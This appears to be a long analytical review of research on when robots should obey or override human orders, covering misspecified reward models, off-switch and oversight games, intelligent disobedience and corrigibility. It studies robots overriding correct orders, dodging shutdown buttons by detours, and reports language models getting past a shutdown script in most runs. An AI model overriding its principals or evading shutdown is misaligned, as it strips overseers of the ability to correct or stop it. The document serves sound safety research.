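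Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions but sees only one of the ten features. Its estimate of that feature's weight is either positive or negative, so it picks the action with either the highest or the lowest value of that feature. The other eight actions are dominated, meaning they can never look best, so the robot overrides any order to take one of them. With two visible features, the actions are points on a plane, and only the corners of the shape they span can look best. Each further feature adds a dimension and turns more of the points into corners.

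| Features the robot sees | Actions that can look best, out of 10 (average) | Long-run autonomy advantage per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | -2.1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | -1.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | -0.9 |
| 9 | 10 | +1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | +1.4 |

The last column is a rough calculation for the 2017 design. Because the features are independent, the robot eventually learns the right relative weights for the ones it sees and picks the action that scores best on them. This earns about 1.54 times the length of the visible part of the weight vector, while obeying the orders earns about 3.35. The robot must see about five features to match obedience. With three, it would obey more than 80% of first orders but eventually earn 0.9 less per round than if it always obeyed.

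Surplus features raise obedience because they give the robot more ways to explain an order as correct. Suppose the robot in the two-option example takes one order a day and allows that the right action might depend on the day of the week, although it doesn't. The robot then has to learn seven preferences, each from a seventh of the orders. It obeys every order in the first week, because each is the first for its weekday. In the third week it does only as well as the simpler robot did in round 3. It eventually reaches the same maximum, but takes about seven times as long.

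### When overriding becomes a loss

A variant of the two-option example shows where the sign changes. Let A be the motorway and B the back road. The owner usually wants A, but B is right in a share $m$ of rounds because her daughter is in the car and would get carsick on the motorway. The car's model has no feature for passengers. The owner still orders the wrong road in a share $e$ of rounds, whichever road is right.

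As long as $m$ and $e$ are both below one half, most of her orders are for A, so the car learns "always A". It is then wrong in exactly the rounds when the daughter is there. It earns $1 - 2m$ per round, an obedient car earns $1 - 2e$, and the long-run advantage is

$$\Delta_\infty = 2\,(e - m)$$

With $e$ at 20% and $m$ at 30%, the advantage is -0.2. The owner orders B in 38% of rounds, and the car overrides her each time. The override corrects a mistake in 14% of rounds and puts the daughter on the motorway in 24%. With $m$ at 15%, the advantage is +0.1, because the car's model is still sometimes wrong, but less often than the owner is.

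Overriding the human helps only if she is wrong more often than the robot's model is. When some mistakes are worse than others, it helps only if her mistakes lose more reward than the model's errors do.

An incomplete model hurts the most reliable people most. Under a correct model, a careful human has little to gain from overrides but nothing to lose. But when the passenger feature is missing and $m$ is 15%, an owner who errs in only 5% of rounds loses 0.2 per round from the car's overrides, while one who errs in 30% gains 0.3.

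Having more or fewer orders doesn't help. More orders only make the car surer of "always A", and with $m$ at 30% the advantage is already about -0.2 in round 3. Even with $m$ at 15%, it is slightly negative in that round (-0.06), because two early trips with the daughter can lead the car to override a correct order for A.

### Testing the model before relying on it

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot should obey at first while it checks its model. They start with *policy mixing*, in which the robot obeys in round $n$ with probability $c_n$ and otherwise makes its own choice, and $c_n$ shrinks towards zero. If the model is right, the robot still reaches the maximum advantage eventually. The simplest version is a burn-in period, in which the robot obeys every order for the first $B$ rounds. In the two-option example, a ten-round burn-in would give up the 2.3 units that a robot with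 a correct model could have added by overriding.

The check uses the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot obeys its first order whenever the order is undominated. It works as follows:

1. For the first $B$ rounds, carry out every order.
2. Treat each of these orders as if it were the only one so far. Estimate the reward parameters from it alone, and see whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate.
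3. Calculate the share of orders that pass:

$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_a \; \hat{\theta}_1(h_i)^{\top}\phi_i(a) = o_i\right\}$$

4. If the share is below $1 - \epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$ that the designer picks, obey every later order too. Otherwise, start to act on the estimate from all the orders so far.

Milli and colleagues write that the share should be close to one if "undominated orders are expected to be rare". They must mean dominated orders, since only those fail.

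With a burn-in of ten orders, the robot with the test had a higher advantage than the one without it when features were missing, and the two did equally well when none were missing. A robot that fails the test obeys from then on and has an advantage of zero, so the test can prevent a loss but can't recover the gain that a better model would have brought.

The test needs the maximum-likelihood robot because that robot fails only when no weights within its bounds make the order best. A Bayesian robot might also reject an order because of its prior. In the earlier example where 90% of owners want A, it overrides every first order for B and so obeys only 74% of first orders. With any $\epsilon$ below about a quarter, it would probably fail the test even though its model is perfect.

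The maximum-likelihood robot can also raise a false alarm if the options are few and the human is noisy. In the earlier example with three car speeds, no weights make the middle speed best, so any order for it is dominated. Suppose each step up in speed is worth 2 units to the owner and her noise parameter is 1.44. She then orders the middle speed by mistake in 19% of rounds. If a single dominated order fails the test, the car has an 88% chance of rejecting a correct model after a burn-in of ten orders. A designer would need to work out how many dominated orders a correct model predicts and set $\epsilon$ accordingly.

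### What the test misses

In the two-option example, every order is the best action under one of the two values of $\theta$, so the car whose model has no passenger feature passes the test with a perfect score, whatever $m$ is. It then starts taking the daughter by motorway.

In the 2017 design too, a robot that sees nine of the ten features can explain any single order, so the test can't detect the missing feature. This does little harm, because the robot still gains 1.1 per round. The test is most sensitive when the robot sees only one or two features, which is also when the robot would lose the most. With three visible features, however, fewer than one order in five is dominated, so a burn-in of ten orders will sometimes contain no dominated orders.

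In the two-option example, each order makes sense on its own, so the car has to look at many orders together to detect that its model omits something. If the car is given the owner's error rate of 20%, it predicts that 20% of her orders will go against the action it has learned. When $m$ is 30%, the actual rate is 38%. An alarm that goes off at 29 or more disagreements in 100 orders would be wrong only about 2% of the time, whether or not the model has the omission.

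The car can also calculate whether to keep overriding. The share of disagreements is $m + e - 2me$, which equals 32% when $m$ and $e$ are both 20%. If it sees more than 32%, it should obey. At 29%, where $m$ is 15%, its model is clearly incomplete but overriding still gains 0.1 per round. The burn-in test doesn't allow for this case, because a robot that fails it never overrides again.

Counting disagreements is much less useful for rare problems with high stakes. Suppose the hidden reason applies in only 2% of rounds, but the wrong action then loses 100 units, and the owner never gets those rounds wrong. The car's omission loses 2 units per round on average, five times as much as the owner's own mistakes. But the share of disagreements rises only from 20% to 21.6%, and the car would need more than 10,000 orders to detect this as reliably as before. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad,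 2025) studies a related problem, in which feedback is biased by an amount $\epsilon$ in a share $\alpha$ of situations. The number of comparisons a learner needs to resolve the error scales with $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$, so halving the share of affected situations doubles the number and halving the bias quadruples it.

All of this requires the car to know the owner's error rate. If it estimates the rate from her orders, it finds nothing wrong with its model. When the daughter's trips come at random, the orders look exactly like those of an owner who always wants A and errs in 38% of rounds. The car therefore overestimates her error rate and expects to gain 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 per round by overriding her. A car that knew the true rate but trusted its model would expect to gain 0.4. Overriding her actually loses 0.2 per round. A wrong noise level did no harm to a maximum-likelihood robot with a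 complete list of features, but here adjusting the noise level to fit the orders hides the missing feature.

The car has a better chance if the hidden reason follows a pattern it can see. If the daughter rides along every weekend, $m$ is 2/7, or about 29%, and the orders for B cluster on Saturdays and Sundays. The robot that learned a separate preference for each day of the week would learn to take the back road at weekends, and its advantage would rise to 0.4 without any passenger feature. This seems to me the best argument for surplus features.

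Carey describes a fault in the robot's model that no amount of counting would reveal. The human repeatedly chooses between a better action, $a^+$, and a worse one, $a^-$. The model treats both as a single action, $a$, and whenever the robot chooses $a$ itself, it performs $a^-$. During the burn-in period, the robot records every order as $a$, exactly as its model predicts, so it passes the test and performs $a^-$ from then on. If the rewards are +1 and -1 and the human errs in 20% of rounds, she receives 1.6 less reward per round on average than she would with an obedient robot. If $a^+$ is shutting down, the robot can ignore that order permanently.

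The burn-in period is safe in this example only if her orders reach the motors without going through the faulty model. Otherwise the robot would perform $a^-$ even while trying to obey. The records list the same action every round, so they can't reveal the fault, and someone outside the system has to notice what the robot is doing.

### Treating apparent noise as a warning

The two-option car took frequent disagreement as evidence about its owner, but it could equally be evidence about the car's own model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) build on this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates the reward weights together with the noise level, whose inverse they call *situational confidence*. If a person's behaviour looks nearly random under every set of weights, the robot concludes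 that its features can't explain what she is doing. They also fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which prevents the rescaling that Theorem 5 relies on.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features, which were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights for these features. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights and had very low confidence in each.

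Two further cases were less clear:

- From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths ignored the laptop, and with all 12 demonstrations the robot's confidence was lower, though it still leaned towards the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's definition went straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy although the robot had the right feature. With all 12, it found the right weights.

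The 2017 simulations couldn't show the first of these problems because their features were independent. When a missing feature is correlated with a visible one, the robot overestimates the visible feature's weight rather than treating the missing feature's effect as noise. The error does no harm until the correlation breaks, as it does when someone moves the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues also tested physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. They first collected pushes from 12 other people and labelled each one by whether the robot had the relevant feature, to learn what level of confidence to expect in each case. Like the known error rate in the two-option example, this gives the robot a standard of comparison that doesn't come from the orders it is trying to interpret.

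In the final experiment, 12 participants corrected either the height of the cup or its angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. A robot that always trusted its model misread pushes meant to straighten the cup as information about its distance from the table. The robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired movement when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to this robot's behaviour, but didn't rate it as better at completing the task.

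The method gives little guidance on whether to obey. The robot in the burn-in test responds to a bad fit by obeying every later order. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could instead dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. A car that did this would ignore the orders it ought to follow from the owner with the carsick daughter. For collaborative settings, they suggest that the robot stop and ask, which seems much safer when the person may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

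They acknowledge that low confidence can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human error. They also see a fundamental problem with very flexible models. A robot with such a model can nearly always find some weights that explain a single demonstration, so it needs many varied demonstrations to discover that none of its hypotheses is right. This conflicts with the advice to include too many features rather than too few. Surplus features make the robot more obedient and may stand in for a missing one, but make it harder to tell that anything is missing. In the 2017 design, the burn-in test stops working altogether once the robot has nine features.

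*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) offers a different signal. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a robot keeps replanning its next few moves.) The robot starts with a limited range of possible parameters, and each human correction rules out part of it. If no parameters in the range fit what the human wants, the remaining region shrinks to nothing at the edge of the range. The robot therefore stops and reports a probable fault if its estimate ends up very close to the edge. A correct value near the edge would presumably trigger the same report.

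### Asking about what is missing

A robot that suspects a feature is missing can ask a person to demonstrate it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops learning weights when its confidence falls below a threshold and asks the person for *feature traces*. These are short movements along which the missing quantity steadily rises or falls, such as moving the cup away from her body. The robot learns a new feature from them, adds it to the list with a weight of zero, and uses her original correction to update the weight.

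*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer study of the same method, reports that participants could teach good features this way and found the procedure intuitive. The learned rewards also generalised better than those from a neural network that learned directly from the raw state and the known features. Traces suit quantities such as distance and angle, which a person can vary by moving the arm. It is less obvious how the owner would use a trace to teach the car about her daughter.

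Sometimes the robot's model includes a feature, but the human hasn't shown how much it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The data fit both explanations equally well. The robot compares the variation with what it would expect if she had been attending to the feature and if she hadn't. It then tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

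In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, demonstrations after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements. Without guidance, extra demonstrations made it worse by 0.018, and when participants first watched the robot's current behaviour, they made it worse by 0.016. The effect is small but consistent. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested whether people can use a correct diagnosis, while the diagnosis itself was tested only in simulation.^^

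More demonstrations are hard work for someone who has already struggled to give good ones, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. Its questions can then focus on what it has yet to learn. In simulation, averaged over 20 set-ups, this gave rewards 13.0% higher than the standard method did after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference in any one set-up was 30.8%, after four questions.

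Part of the improvement came from suppressing irrelevant features, whose weights otherwise reflected chance patterns in the ten initial demonstrations. Such features do no lasting harm in Milli's simulations,^^^ but here they did noticeable harm because the robot had so little data.

In the accompanying study, again with 12 people, the new method and an explanation of what to look at each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis here too. In simulation, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard something it had learned correctly, so it did worse at first, until the answers made up for the loss. When only one feature was in doubt, explanations also made performance decline after the first few questions, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

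Both studies assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so neither method would reveal that passengers matter if the list omits them. The person can add the feature herself if the system lets her. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind each allow only one type of change, such as adding a feature, removing one or widening its scope. These methods also depend on her realising that the car keeps choosing the motorway because its model leaves out passengers, when to her it may look as if the car is ignoring her.

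## Can a robot override bad orders and still obey the ones that must not fail?

The owner whose car keeps taking the motorway may never find out that its model leaves out her daughter. She would still be safer if the car always obeyed at least one order, such as the order to stop, regardless of its model. Several designs aim to provide this protection without returning to blind obedience, by binding the robot to certain orders, limiting what it can do when it disagrees, or making it check with a person first.

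### A built-in order to shut down

Carey studied whether a robot that learns its owner's values will obey a shutdown order if its program contains a mistake. In his first game, which has no off switch, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is thus worth 2 or -50. The human knows $\theta$ and orders one of the two actions.

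In 10% of games, a sign error in the reward function makes the robot value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. This equals 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders. It can learn $\theta$ from her orders, but neither value would change its choice.

The sign error and a $\theta$ of 1 occur together in 5% of games. These games contribute 0.05 × (-50) = -2.5 to the expected value. Since no game earns more than 2, the human loses on average however she gives her orders, and her best possible average is -1.05.

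Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky action. If the robot decides for itself whether to comply, nothing changes, because the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code it to shut down on request, she can always order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9. Her average rises to 1.45 if she orders the risky action whenever $\theta$ is 0.

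The built-in shutdown also tolerates some human error. If she follows the better strategy but makes the wrong shutdown decision one time in five, she stops some good actions and fails to stop some disasters, but her average is still 0.75.

She loses this protection if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route on which she can't order a shutdown. The faulty robot believes its reward function is hers, so it has no reason to think she would want to stop it. But its model of her includes a chance, below 1%, that she gives a random order, and it takes the detour to avoid that risk. The loss of 2.5 then returns.

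Carey tries two ways of paying the robot so that it won't avoid the button:

- A large reward for shutting down works on the faulty robot, but it also makes the working robot shut down every time, so the human gets 0.
- *Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the robot as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, this works if the detour costs the robot a little. If the detour earns it a little, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour and the human again has no strategy with a positive average.

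A version that kept the robot exactly indifferent at all times would leave its choices undefined. Letting the human break the ties would give her control of every decision where the robot could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey does not solve this problem.

He argues instead for a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously. It should work even if the rest of the program contains large errors. The module must be able to override the robot's actions. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and should have some small incentive to keep it. All of this should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong.

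Carey thinks such a system is quite feasible but doesn't describe one. The module's code looks like the easier part. Whether the robot has an incentive to get around the module depends on the rest of the program, which may contain the errors.

### Refusing harmful orders

A guide dog can refuse a command but doesn't choose another destination for its handler. The Intelligent Disobedience Game of Hornig and Mirsky gives a robot the same limited power. The robot and human move on if the robot obeys and stay where they are if it refuses.

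The handler scores +1 for reaching her goal and -1 if she comes to harm, and either event ends the game. She knows which commands reach the goal, but only the dog knows which of the others are harmful. In a one-step game, she gives a command that reaches the goal if there is one, and the dog obeys. If there isn't one, she scores 0 whatever she says, because the dog refuses harmful commands.

In longer games, the dog can gain by leading her into a safety trap and collecting points for its refusals there. Hornig and Mirsky argue that she can prevent this wherever a command would reach the goal, by repeating that command. The dog loses a point each time it refuses, so it obeys rather than lose points for ever.

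This argument depends on her patience. If the dog knows that she gives up after three refusals, it can lose 3 points and earn them back in the trap, since the game doesn't discount later rewards. The trap is attractive only because the dog earns points for refusing. If the dog instead lost a point for obeying a harmful command and earned nothing for refusing one, it would still refuse the same commands but gain nothing by entering a trap.

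The game also assumes that the dog recognises harm without error. Suppose 5% of the handler's commands are harmful and the dog misses one in twenty of these. Over 100 commands, the handler has a 22% chance of being harmed. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make such mistakes, and that real hazards move while the environment in their game stays fixed. Their handler errs only because she lacks information, so the game doesn't cover a person who knows the facts and gives a careless order.

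The two-option example does cover her. Suppose the robot can refuse an order, which is worth 0, but can't take the other action instead. The human still errs in 20% of rounds, and the robot has made up its mind about which action is right:

| What the robot does when it disagrees | Reward per round if the robot is right | Reward per round if the robot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 |
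| Refuses | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Takes the other action | 1 | -1 |

Refusal gives up half of the possible gain and avoids half of the possible loss, but it is never the best policy on average here. The robot should take the other action if it is more than 80% likely to be right, and obey if it is less than 80% likely.

This changes when a wrong action does more harm than a right one does good. If the wrong action is worth -10 instead of -1, and she still errs in 20% of rounds, refusal is best whenever the robot's chance of being right is between about 29% and 98%. So the case for a robot that can only refuse is strongest when a mistake does a lot of harm and doing nothing is safe. That is true for a guide dog at a kerb, but not for a car in the fast lane, where stopping is dangerous too.

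### Deciding when to refuse

Real robots don't receive a list of harmful commands. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out a five-step process, which she developed with Peter Stone, for working out whether to refuse:

1. *Global objectives.* The robot has standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. *Local objectives.* It works out what she wants at the moment, for example to reach a shop.
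3. *Plan recognition.* It infers how she means to get there.
4. *Consistency check.* It tests whether her plan fits both kinds of objective.
5. *Mediation.* If the plan doesn't fit, the robot proposes another one, asks her to clarify, or overrides the command if it has to.

Because the robot looks at the plan behind an order, it can object early. The next turn may be safe but lead to a crossing that the handler can't manage. If the guide robot suggests another route before the turn, it still gets her to the shop instead of leaving her stranded when it refuses at the crossing. However, the third step relies on the kind of inference that goes wrong when a model leaves something out, so the robot could misread her plan and object to a good turn.

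Mirsky also describes what disobedience means at different levels of autonomy, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles:

| Level | Autonomy | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
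| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within constraints | A warehouse robot breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist gives a farm over to a crop outside its original mission |

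The boundaries between the levels are loose. At level 1, the user is supposed to have the final say, but the grammar checker ignores what she said. The scale still helps show what a designer would be permitting. At levels 2 and 3, the robot interferes with a single action. At level 4, it breaks a constraint that people imposed in advance. A shutdown order is also such a constraint, so a designer who wants a robot to leave a burning warehouse has to specify which constraints it may never break.

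Mirsky suggests starting with fully cooperative settings, clear limits on what the robot may do alone, and ultimate control for its human designers. She also warns that someone could exploit the ability to disobey to make a system override its own safeguards. She proposes a second layer of protection for the disobedience mechanism but doesn't say how it would work.

### Asking before acting

A robot that is unsure about an order or a plan can also ask. Asking takes time and attention, so the robot has to decide when it is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision as a game, adding a control layer to an existing AI agent whose behaviour stays fixed. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the control layer either lets it act ("play") or defers to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace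 the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

Their main theorem concerns a robot that stops asking in one situation because acting alone is better for it. Under two conditions, the change can't make the human worse off. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's expected total reward splits into a shared part $\Phi$ and a private part:

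$$V^{\text{robot}} = \Phi + U^{\text{robot}}, \qquad V^{\text{human}} = \Phi + U^{\text{human}}$$

The robot can't influence the private part of its payoff, so if it gains by acting alone, $\Phi$ must have risen. The human gets the same rise, plus any change in $U^{\text{human}}$. The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that $U^{\text{human}}$ doesn't fall when the robot asks less. This assumption could fail for someone who likes being consulted for its own sake.

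A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the robot and the human the same reward, but this makes the theorem trivial, because whatever is good for one is then good for the other. Overman and Bayati use a reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one test, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If overseeing always produces a safe action and nothing else affects the reward, the robot should ask whenever the chance that its action is unsafe exceeds (0.1 + 0.1)/50, or 0.4%.

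With this shared reward, they prove that if any way of playing avoids all unsafe actions, one of the safe ways has the lowest oversight cost. Neither player can then reduce the cost alone without giving up safety. They also bound the loss on the original task. If each correction loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with leaving the agent alone, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10.

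The guarantee weakens quickly if the two rewards differ. If each player's reward can depart from a common part by up to $\kappa$ per step, a robot that benefits from asking less may reduce the human's total reward by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With the same discount factor, a $\kappa$ of 0.1 allows a loss of 40. This is a worst case, and in a test with unequal penalties the players still learned to avoid every unsafe action.

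In the main grid test, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a map and then put lava in three places on its usual route. The simulated human didn't know the way and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. As the two players learned, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and interventions ended up at about 28% of steps.

In another experiment, one language model decided when to ask and a second played the human supervisor. They trained on 114 scenarios involving software tools and were tested on 30 new ones. In a typical scenario, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. By the end of training, the first model asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the scenario defines which steps are risky. Overman and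 Bayati leave tests with real supervisors to future work.

In their design, the human can't intervene when the robot chooses to act. They deliberately exclude forced intervention to study what would make a robot defer voluntarily. The design therefore offers no protection against an error like Carey's, because a robot that counted the penalty for unsafe actions as a bonus would never ask the human.

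### When asking doesn't help

A robot may also decide not to ask because it expects the answer to be useless. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a warehouse example. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see. She values the retrieval at 430 if the shelf is sound and -840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead.

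If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, she will still expect 49 after it asks and will still say yes. Because asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her answer, the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. She would oversee only if she already thought the chance of damage was above 34%.

If the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, the operator stops the retrieval as soon as it asks. The robot assigns a 50% probability to this operator minding damage that much. Asking is worthwhile if the probability is above 100/840, or about 12%. Compared with never asking, the agreed signal is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 - 100) = 96 per proposal. The operator's estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask, because she learns from the question that the shelf is damaged.

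Over repeated rounds, the operator and robot may reach the same result without an agreement. The operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can ask even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Asking loses 100 now and the benefit starts a round later, so the robot needs to be a little surer that she minds before it asks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probability required rises from 12% to 13%.

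Tong's robot knows for certain whether the shelf is damaged. A less reliable robot's false alarms could make its questions useless again. Suppose only one shelf in twenty is damaged, and the robot asks about every damaged shelf but also about some sound ones. If it asks about more than roughly 10% of the sound shelves, the chance of damage after a question stays below 34%, and the operator should go on saying yes, which leaves her no safer than if the robot never asked.

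### Ranking deference above the task

In the oversight games, the robot weighs the cost of asking against the danger. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* removes that choice by making deference more important than anything the robot could gain from its task. The robot has five separate rewards, from the most to the least important:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
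3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing its task well

The robot adds them up with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$. The weights have to differ by enough that no gain lower on the list can make up for a loss higher up. For waiting, the condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

where $B$ is the most that the task can be worth, for good or ill. Waiting scores +1 on the first reward and acting alone scores -1, a difference of $2\alpha_1$. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can favour acting alone by at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$. If the condition holds, acting without approval never pays, however sure the robot is of its plan.

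In the two-option example, this robot would earn the same as the one that can only refuse. It proposes an action and the human approves or vetoes it, so again an action happens only if they agree. The robot earns 0.8 per round if it has the right answer and -0.2 if it has the wrong one. These figures don't account for the human having to approve every action.

Nayebi proves that a robot can satisfy the deference requirements and still do the human more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he has to add Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who sometimes fails to stop the robot when she should.

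He also allows for mistakes in the five rewards, since a real system would have to learn them from data. In a single round, the probability that the robot acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistakes. This limit is reassuring if the mistakes are small, but if the robot learned the deference reward with the wrong sign, the error would be about as large as the reward itself and the limit would guarantee nothing.

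His theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to be larger than a quantity based on the sum of all the weights and the discount factor $\gamma$. The margin for caution is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the weights add up to more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$, so the requirement can be met only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. This means the robot must value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Even then, the upper bound on the probability of failure grows more than tenfold with every added round. The theorem is therefore of little use for robots that plan ahead, which are the ones with a reason to avoid a shutdown.

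### Deferring to a rational human who knows less

Compulsory deference has a downside even if the human never errs. In the original off-switch game, a robot loses nothing by waiting for a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) lets the human and the robot observe different things. Overman and Bayati report its finding that private information can then lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown.

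A small example shows how. A car can take a short cut over a bridge. Only the car knows whether it has winter tyres, and only its owner knows whether the bridge is icy. All four combinations are equally likely, and the short cut is worth:

| | Clear bridge | Icy bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Winter tyres | 3 | 1 |
| Summer tyres | 1 | -5 |

If the car always waits for her decision, she allows the short cut when the bridge is clear and refuses it when the bridge is icy, because she expects an icy crossing to average -2. This earns 1 per trip. The car earns 1.25 if it goes ahead without asking on winter tyres and waits only on summer tyres. Although she makes no mistake, she would have refused an icy crossing that was safe on winter tyres.

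She can also learn from whether the car waits. If it waits only when it has summer tyres, she can infer from its question that it has them. According to Nayebi, this explains Garber and colleagues' finding that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait.

Nayebi's ranking makes the car wait in every case, which lowers the payoff by up to 0.25 per trip. His version of the game also lets the robot send messages. If the car can tell the owner that it has winter tyres, the owner makes the right decision every time and the trip earns 1.25 with no loss of control. Requiring the robot to defer therefore loses the least when the robot can explain what it knows and the human can understand and trust the explanation.

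### Is a shutdown guarantee worth its cost?

Thorstad doubts that the more demanding guarantees are worth their drawbacks. His main example is a method by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. A neutral agent makes every possible run length equally likely and does as well as it can within whichever length it gets.

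Thorstad considers a small grid game in which the agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays its shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins it gives up. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the ordinary one gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others that run for the same time, differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

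Thorstad also thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is thin. In a study he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 got past the script and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over every other, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

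In a separate test of three leading models, a team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the behaviour reflects unclear instructions, and he notes that no harm depended on whether the models stopped. These are fair objections to treating the study as evidence of a coming catastrophe. But the study shows that a shutdown script outside the model is not enough if the model can get around it, which is the problem in Carey's third game.

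An agent may carry on after a request to stop even if it treats the request as evidence, as Thorstad hopes it will. The sign error in Carey's robot makes carrying on look better whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the robot learns from the request can make it stop. Carey therefore argues that a shutdown order is needed most when the robot's own reasoning has gone wrong, so obedience to the order can't depend on that reasoning.

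Carey's game can also be used to calculate when the guarantee is worthwhile. If the chance of a sign error is $p$, the human's best expected payoff is $1.5 - 25.5p$ without a built-in shutdown and $1.5 - 0.5p$ with one. The guarantee therefore adds $25p$, so if providing it lowers the payoff by 0.25 per game, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1%. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 50, the threshold would be about 0.1%. The disagreement is mainly about how likely a serious fault is and how much harm it would do, and Carey chose his 10% figure as an illustration, not from data.

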